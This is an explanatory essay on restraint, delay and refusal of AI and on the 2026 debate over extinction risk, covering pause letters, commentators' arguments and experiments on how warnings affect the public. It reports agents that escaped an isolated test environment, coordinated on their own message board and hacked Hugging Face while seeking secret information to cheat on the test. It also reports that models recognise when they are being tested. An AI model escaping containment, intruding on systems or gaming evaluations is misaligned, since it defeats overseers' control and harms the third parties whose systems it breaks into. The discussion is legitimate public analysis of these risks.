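# Restraint and refusal of technology in the debate over AI risk

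## What restraint and refusal mean, and why AI raised the question

Restraint toward a technology means choosing not to make, deploy or use it as fast or as widely as one could. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made restraint a political question. Some builders of the most capable AI systems say publicly that such systems might kill everyone, and most of them continue building. By the end of 2026, company heads, a US president and Pope Leo XIV, in an encyclical that May, had joined the debate. People disagree about whether the danger is real, and those who think it is disagree about whether to use AI more carefully, develop it more slowly or leave some of it unbuilt.

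A family that owns phones but keeps them away from the dinner table practises restraint. Delay is restraint for a limited time or until a stated condition holds, as when parents decide that their daughter will get a phone at fourteen. Refusal has no end point. An uncle who has never owned a smartphone and does not mean to has refused it. A moratorium is a delay that binds a whole group, such as an agreement among the parents of every child in a school year to wait until fourteen. The agreement ensures that no child is the only one without a phone, which one family cannot do alone.

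Delay and refusal can be hard to tell apart. Parents who tell their child "you can have a phone when you're fourteen" are plainly delaying. If they say "when phones are good for children", they might be delaying or politely refusing, depending on whether anything could ever persuade them.

### Who holds back, and from what

The slogan "stop AI" leaves out who should stop and what they should stop doing.

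Restraint can come from a single person, such as a researcher who quits, or from a community, such as a congregation that decides together which devices its members keep at home. It can also come from a profession. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from different organisms, while they worked out safety rules. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites that halt as a precedent for AI. Companies can hold back too. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each paused some of their tests after models misbehaved in them, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A state can also act. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a framework for federal officials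 to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). All states could also hold back together, by treaty.

Restraint or refusal can apply to research, building, deployment or use. Research is finding out how to do something. Building a large AI model mostly means training it, a long and expensive computation in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Deployment makes the trained model available to customers, and use is what customers do with it. A halt at one stage can leave the others unaffected. If every company stopped training tomorrow, office workers could keep using the models they already have.

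Real demands fall in very different places on this grid. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter expressly did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and the institute added in its FAQs that products already on the market could stay there. The institute used the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for how powerful a system was, and applied the pause above some threshold.

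That same week the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models. This demand was different because it concerned only one company's deployment. OpenAI could have fully obeyed such an order and gone on training stronger models in private.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, is shorter and more sweeping. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Two signatories have described the statement in opposite ways. One, writing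 in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The proposed prohibition is a delay under the definitions above, because the statement includes conditions for lifting it. Whether it would work as a refusal depends on how long those conditions would take to meet, and the statement sets no date.

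A fourth demand concerns only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. At a New York forum in September 2026, which the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on them.

| Demand | Who would hold back | From what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, with governments as a fallback | Building: training above the level of GPT-4 | At least six months |
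| Request to the Federal Trade Commission, March 2023 | One company, on a regulator's order | Deployment: new GPT releases | No stated term |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Every developer, under a prohibition | Building: superintelligence only | Until scientists agree and the public consents |
| Call for a weapons treaty, September 2026 | The states that join | Autonomous weapons; the treaty would settle whether this covers building, use or both | For negotiators to settle |

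Someone can consistently support one row and reject the next. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the superintelligence statement, also wants developers to rapidly build powerful AI tools for curing diseases.

### What frontier AI can do, and what people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. When the 2023 letter came out, most people knew frontier AI as a chatbot that answered one message at a time. As of late 2026, companies also run their best models as agents. An agent receives a goal, then plans, writes and runs code, and operates other software, sometimes for days, without a person approving each step. Several agents can work on the same job. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown security flaw and used it on the way into another company's servers.

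The models have also become harder to examine. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as saying that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The public also sees only some of the most advanced models. The agent that did most of the work in July, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

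People's fears about such systems range from lost skills, at the mild end, through lost jobs to a threat to humanity's survival. Someone who lets a machine do all their writing or arithmetic may forget how to do it themselves. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September 2026, in which 80% of roughly 2,300 respondents expected extensive job losses within five to ten years, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The exact figures deserve some caution because the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

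Other fears concern what people do to one another with AI. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms of systems already in use. It also points to researchers who showed in 2022 that a model meant for designing medicines could instead generate new biochemical weapons. The most extreme fear is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction. The usual worry is loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues an aim they never intended and they cannot stop it.

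The kind of restraint that would help depends largely on which harm a person fears. Someone afraid of forgetting how to write can stop using chatbots, and this works whatever other people do. An illustrator who refuses to use AI keeps the skill but may still lose clients. A personal decision not to use AI offers no protection against extinction, because a disaster that started in one laboratory would reach users and non-users alike. This is why calls for moratoriums and treaties come mostly from people who fear the largest harms.

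### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March 2023, and later had more than 31,000. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it. The drafters believed that the companies would have liked to pause but that competition kept them from doing so. The companies kept training models, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and was testing a more capable model.

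The superintelligence statement followed on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. More than 134,000 people have now signed. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% backed the unregulated status quo. The poll is weak evidence of US public opinion because the institute campaigns on the issue, but the list of signatories is better evidence that the worry had spread well beyond one political camp.

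On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to share. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion the week before and already suspected an AI agent acting on its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model for internal research could hack. It ran the test in an environment cut off from the internet, with certain safeguards disabled so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents began communicating with one another in ways the staff had not expected, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. ABC13 Houston reports that they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers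 who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a message board of their own.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody intended any of this, and that the monitoring it applies to its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is a fair reason not to expect an ordinary customer's chatbot to start breaking into servers. It is less reassuring about the laboratories, because OpenAI had switched off other protections and was relying on isolation, which failed to contain the models. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week of OpenAI's, according to MPR News.

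On 8 September Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He was leaving the industry altogether, which makes his choice a refusal. Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the hazards, he thought, but carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise move faster. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

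The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills notes that Coxon gave up money to say this, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. But Mills also notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise on safety, so he was predicting where the pressure to race would lead.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes his view that the risk from current systems is low, which the headlines mostly left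 out. The number drew attention because of Hubinger's job, but it is a personal judgement that nobody can check like a measurement.

On 10 September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the labs to pace their work. The commentator Sharp thought the whole conversation absurd (*Some of All Fears*, 2026).

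President Trump at first sided with those who dismissed the risks. On 14 September he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Fifteen days later he announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

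By 9 November the tone had changed again. Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable, that he would work with Democrats on safeguards and that "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. These details come from *特朗普称AI风险可控* (2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix's summary of the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

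This reversal was smaller than it appears from the two quotations. Trump had signed the vetting order in June, three months before the "hoax" post, so he had already accepted the idea of a short delay before deployment when he dismissed the fears behind longer delays. He did not say which further guardrails he would accept.

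## The case for avoiding both alarm and complacency

By the autumn of 2026 the public had heard an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and had heard the president call such fears a hoax. Many commentators disliked both messages. They argued for something in between, usually along these lines:

1. AI poses a real danger.
2. People who panic about it make bad decisions.
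3. People who dismiss it make no decisions, so they have nothing ready if the danger arrives.
4. People should therefore worry about AI in a measured way, enough to act but not so much that they act badly.

Most writers defend one or two of these lines and take the rest for granted. Oren Cass touches on most of them in an essay for Commonplace magazine, excerpted in Welborn's *How to Worry About AI* (2026) on the website HotAir. Cass denies that AI risk is a hoax, and complains that "the pitched battle between catastrophism and complacency" has left too little room for pragmatism. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) is blunter on the second line, arguing that panic "helps exactly no one" and harms people's ability to think about AI and make sensible policy.

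The conclusion is hard to reject, partly because it is nearly true by definition. If alarmism means worrying more than the evidence warrants and complacency means worrying less, nobody will defend either. Presumably Coxon did not think he was going beyond the evidence when he resigned from Anthropic, nor did Trump think he was ignoring it when he posted about a hoax. They disagree about what the evidence supports, and the argument cannot settle that. It is more useful as a guide to the mistakes people make once they have started worrying or have decided not to.

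### Belief, feeling and response

"Alarm" can describe how likely someone thinks a disaster is, how frightened they are, or what they want done about it. People often wrongly infer one of these from another.

A person can support drastic action on AI risk without feeling alarmed. Suppose two newspaper columnists, Ruth and Daniel, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Ruth lies awake over it and Daniel sleeps well, so most readers would call Ruth the alarmist. Yet both might want governments to halt the training of stronger models tomorrow, and for the same reasons. They might want this because of the 10% chance, the size of the loss, and the prospect that a halt would work, none of which depends on how worried they feel. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing can close it calmly.

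People can also be afraid without acting. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, gives the example of the poet Philip Larkin, whose fear of old age and death, Oliver writes, poisoned the years he had. The technology writer Karpf objects to the word "worrier" on similar grounds. He says that where he has some power over events, he spends much less time worrying than making plans.

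Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, makes the related complaint that Coxon never said what people are supposed to do. This is a little harsh, because Coxon acted on his belief and said that private companies should not decide alone. Still, most readers do not work at an AI laboratory, so they cannot follow his example by resigning from one.

People's beliefs about the danger of AI also do not determine how they respond to it. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence, but thinks the attempt can do damage. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero could still favour restraint because of that damage alone.

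Feelings about AI risk are harder to judge than beliefs, which can be checked against the evidence, or responses, which can be weighed against their downsides. No particular amount of fear is correct for a 10% risk, so the best test is probably whether the fear helps the person do anything useful. When a commentator tells the public to calm down, it is therefore worth checking whether they have argued that the risk is small or only objected to the tone.

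### What the critics of alarm object to

A common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from everything else. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the predictions will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, child pornography, violations of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Franzen is more afraid of humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, is very worried about cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure.

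None of these people is complacent. They think the public's mistake is fearing the wrong thing rather than fearing too much. In *How to worry about A.I. without despairing*, a column in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Sawyer (2026) tells readers that they probably worry about AI for the wrong reasons, "or at least not all of the reasons".

The harm AI is already doing does not show that extinction is unlikely. The economist Daron Acemoglu described such harms and concluded that people should stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander mocked this inference in the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* By the same logic, he replied, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires. The parody does not refute Albergotti's complaint, which is about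 people's limited attention. But that complaint depends on extinction warnings actually pushing nearer harms out of people's minds, which is a question for experiments.

Another complaint is that the warnings are vague. A writer in RealClearWorld read resignation letters and posts declaring the world in peril and found that hardly any explained how the peril would unfold. According to Ball, when CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had.

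Critics have also objected to the detailed scenarios that other people have supplied. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker heads the section "Really? Really?" The demand for specifics is fair, but a detailed story is less likely than a vague one because every added detail must also come true. A reader can therefore find this scenario ridiculous and still think that one of the many other routes might lead to disaster.

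Sharp argues against several routes to an AI catastrophe. He writes that weapons that could kill billions are very hard to make, that launching a nuclear missile involves several people at separate steps, and that most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups. These are good reasons to doubt those scenarios, but they don't rule out ones that nobody has thought of.

Sharp also calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable", which is an unfair description of at least one he quotes. Amodei wrote on 12 September that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called this a worry, which is less than a firm prediction, but he gave a timeframe and an estimate of the damage, so readers will have a fair idea by September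 2027 of whether he was right.

Sharp's argument from the track record of past alarms is stronger. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots, too dangerous to release. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds examples from other subjects. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now holds 8 billion. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, also sees a familiar pattern, which he calls "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism".

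Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, worries that frightened governments will rush to regulate AI. He thinks existing law, with some changes, can handle the threats. He prefers this to industry self-regulation or a comprehensive new AI law because, in his view, supporters of both treat AI as one technology. He sees it instead as many tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, which already have rules.

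Lind emphasizes an unlikely agreement between Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden. Khan wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But in the passage Lind quotes, she added that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which does not mean that existing laws are enough. Lind's approach also suits some harms better than others. A medical regulator can deal with a bad diagnostic tool, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing and belonged to no field with its own regulator. Nor can a lawsuit after the event remedy a harm that leaves nobody to sue.

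### Why dismissal is risky

Oliver noticed how little the warnings changed anyone's day. The trainers at his gym brought up the end of the world, decided within thirty seconds that it wouldn't happen, and told him to work on his shoulder presses. He calls this the Millennium Bug shrug. Before the year 2000, experts warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail at midnight. Oliver, who reported on the story for two years, thinks almost nothing happened because thousands of people spent those years fixing dates, but many people remember the episode as a false alarm.

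Some predicted disasters did not happen because people worried enough to prevent them, so a disaster that never arrived does not always count against worrying. The comparison between the Y2K bug and AI is weaker in one respect, because programmers in 1998 knew what the fault was, when it would strike and how to repair it. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic has no such plan for superintelligence, so taking the warning seriously does not tell anyone what to fix.

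Oliver also recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five American missiles approaching in 1983. Petrov correctly judged that the system was wrong. Oliver concludes that a person could always intervene with nuclear weapons, while AI may leave "no space for a Petrov". The story also supports the case against alarm, because an officer who panicked might have reported an attack.

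In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, Orsi (2026) answers the track record differently. People who shrug off doomsday predictions, he writes, will "be wrong exactly once", and nobody will be left to point it out. Anyone alive to look back would see a long run of survival, whether the dangers had been small or large. This weakens the CSIS argument, but it doesn't make any particular prophecy more believable, since every doomsday cult could say the same.

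Orsi thinks extinction from AI is "quite unlikely", but he criticizes people who find this reassuring, because a disaster can be awful without killing everyone. He argues that AI systems may do something illegal or unsafe because it is the most efficient solution. They also produce work that looks good enough but contains mistakes that people notice later or never. They make incompetent people more capable, including incompetent terrorists. They also reduce the effort needed to do harm, which used to deter some people. Forty years ago, sending an anonymous threat took paper, an envelope, a stamp and some care. The number of threats rose sharply once people could send one online in less than a minute.

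People can also dismiss concerns with reassuring generalities. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* criticises Vice President JD Vance for answering worries about jobs by saying that AI will raise productivity. Higher productivity overall can still leave some people worse off. Moving car-parts factories to Mexico raised the productivity of the American car industry, but some towns lost their jobs and much of their purpose.

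### Two versions of a middle course

Cass draws his position on AI from the debate over climate change. In 2015, he recalls, President Barack Obama said that no challenge posed a greater threat to future generations, and France's president said that the future of life was at stake. Cass thought people could accept the physics of warming and still reject the poorly reasoned chains of cause and effect that led from warming to catastrophe. He thinks this pragmatic approach to climate is now winning, and he wants to try it on AI because people usually cope, if imperfectly.

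The climate analogy is imperfect because AI has no equivalent of the temperature records and agreed physics that both sides in Cass's old argument could start from. That makes it much harder to tell how much of the worry about AI is sound. Muddling through also takes time and the chance to correct mistakes, and the people most afraid of AI expect to have neither. Cass partly recognizes the problem, admitting that his own habits of mind may lead him to reject any prediction of cataclysm, and that this would serve him badly if one were coming. National Review had earlier published a similar view with less self-doubt, that AI would bring some messy mistakes, "but we can handle it".

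The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which happen at different speeds. Because the later stages are slow, they expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades.

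They therefore favour reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, the likely harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

The record since then is mixed for them. The systems themselves have advanced very quickly, and agents can now work alone for days. That progress does not refute a forecast about adoption, and twenty months is hardly long enough to test a forecast that spans decades.

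The July break-in is a better test of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about control. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball quotes, sees it as ordinary negligence, since OpenAI's engineers accidentally left the model a route to the internet while the usual safeguards were off. Ball adds that staff could have switched the model off at any time had they been paying attention. That interpretation calls for better security, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents' unforeseen coordination is odd behaviour for a tool, and having to watch tools this closely makes a company's job harder than the word "normal" suggests.

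Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range, and have not tried to put probabilities on it. This limits their case, because someone can agree with them about the median and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### Objections to the middle

People often make the mistake of treating a position as true because it lies between two others. If one friend says that a mushroom is deadly and another says that it is delicious, eating half of it is not a sensible compromise. The mistake is easy to make in the debate about AI, and people can also change which position seems moderate by proposing a more extreme one. A six-month pause on training was a radical demand in March 2023, but the same pause looks moderate next to a prohibition on superintelligence.

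A careful defender of measured concern can answer that "measured" means in proportion to the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject an assumption that optimists and pessimists share, which is that AI will be something like a separate species. Their position is therefore not a midpoint between the two. This answer works, but it means that nobody can use the word "measured" to rule out in advance measures that look extreme today. If the evidence turned out to support a 50% chance of extinction, measured concern would require such measures.

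A second objection is that alarm is proportionate if the risk from AI is 10%, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity higher still, at between one in five and one in three.

The objection is right about how to respond, subject to the drawbacks of the drastic action and how far it would reduce the risk, but it gives no reason to prefer Ruth's nights to Daniel's. The weak point is the belief in Hubinger's figure, which Ball writes seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". There are no past superintelligences whose disasters we could count, so the figure cannot be a frequency like an airline's crash rate. It is a degree of belief, and it deserves only as much trust as the reasoning behind it. Ball thinks the journalists who repeated it showed no curiosity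 about that reasoning.

Rejecting the 10% estimate does not show that the risk is zero, however. A government that allows training to continue because the estimate is unreliable is acting on a low estimate of its own, which is no better supported. *Bring AI under human control*, an editorial in the Catholic weekly The Tablet, makes roughly this argument, saying that politicians have to take note even if the assessment of the risk is exaggerated. That is reasonable for precautions that require little sacrifice, but the case for more demanding ones depends heavily on whether the real figure is 10% or 0.1%.

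R. J. Snell makes the philosophical objection in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a reply to the technology entrepreneur Brendan McCord. McCord had proposed a rational "third way" between pessimists and accelerationists, with reason as umpire. Snell argues that this kind of reason can identify the means to a goal but not which goals are worth having, just as someone who understood only the physics of a moving ball could not umpire a game. Weighing the benefits and harms of AI, in his view, requires a substantial account of what a good human life is. Because people disagree about such accounts, he concludes that no third way can be neutral between them.

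Snell takes his account of ethics from Aristotle, for whom ethics is about how people get from what they are to what they could be at their best. He admits that many will find this account false or outdated, but says this does not weaken his case because he never claimed to be neutral. He also says that he is "all for a third, sober path", but complains that McCord's version has no content.

Aristotelians, utilitarians and most other people agree that human extinction would be terrible, so they can argue about its probability without first agreeing on the good life. Snell's point has much more force for losses that some people would not count as losses. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026) argues that AI would cause moral and cultural harms even if someone could guarantee safety. One harm it cites is that human intelligence is no longer the only general intelligence in the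 world. People who never valued that distinction will not see the harm, and no amount of testing will settle the matter. Decisions about delay also depend partly on values, because a society has to choose how many years of faster medical research to give up for a lower risk.

### Whether companies spread fear for profit

Many critics think the fear of AI is a sales pitch. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says "the paranoia is the marketing" and quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that scaring off customers is no concern "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Pitcher thinks that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all, because investment depends on the attention. Duncan instead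 suspects that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

Each of these accusations would need different evidence. If companies want investors, they gain from sounding powerful whether or not new laws are passed. If they want to shut out rivals, they need rules, and the test is whether the rules they ask for would burden small competitors more than themselves. Stilgoe's smokescreen claim could be true even if no one intended it, since talk of extinction could hide nearer harms by accident.

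The charge that people who warn of AI catastrophe are simply insincere looks weak, and even the critics mostly drop it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* points out that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder, kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but it allows that they might believe it. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. If the fear were marketing, executives ought to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says he saw the opposite. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press. That is one man's account of private conversations, but he gave up money to leave and had no obvious commercial motive.

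Ball's later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes the subtler accusation that the industry has spent years promoting the idea of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and has done it so well that the men now seem to believe it themselves. On this view they are sincere but wrong, because the story flatters them by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous. This is psychologically plausible, but the danger could still be real, since people can also be vain about building something that is in fact dangerous.

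A danger can be real even if a company profits from fear of it, as smoke alarm makers do from fear of fire. Someone's motive matters most when there is only their word to go on. Hubinger's 10% estimate rests on his judgement, so it is fair to ask about his employer and his record. Duncan makes a similar point in the section heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem". The evidence that the Hugging Face break-in happened does not depend on OpenAI's honesty, because the victim noticed it before OpenAI announced it. However, OpenAI did commission the outside investigation into how it happened.

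The same check applies to people who play the danger down. A company that wants to keep training has a financial reason to call the risk manageable, and a president who wants the industry to grow has a political one. Some people who warn of the danger have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". His independence makes him a better witness than a chief executive, and he knows a great deal about how neural networks learn. But any estimate of extinction also depends on how hard it is to make a biological weapon and how governments would behave in an emergency, and he has no special knowledge of either.

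## How warnings about AI affect the people who hear them

Many complaints about the tone of AI warnings are predictions about how the audience will react. Critics say that talk of extinction makes people forget nearer harms, that fear paralyses them, and that a failed warning makes them ignore the next one. Researchers have tested the claim about nearer harms directly on thousands of people reading about AI. Most of the good evidence about fear and failed warnings comes from health campaigns and storms, so applying it to AI takes some care.

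### Whether extinction crowds out nearer harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call the idea that such talk draws attention away from present harms the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants.

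The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about the harms AI causes now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so they differed in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

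The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 of them, and without the correction some would look true by chance.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
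|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction hypothesis, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. People in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

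This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each harm separately and could give them all high scores, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Finding out would require tracking grants and hearings.

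Public opinion in the autumn of 2026 is at least consistent with the experiments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. The figures come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after weeks of headlines about extinction. Concern for workers might have been higher in August, but it was still widespread after those headlines.

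### Whether fear paralyses

Reading about the dangers of AI can change people's views of it within an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and questioned them before and after. After reading, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if that view had changed than if it had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but some of that change may be due to the questions about testing, which were different the second time. Their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed.

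In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Human-sounding language is only one part of tone, but the result suggests that critics of AI warnings should worry more about whether the warnings are true than about how they are phrased.

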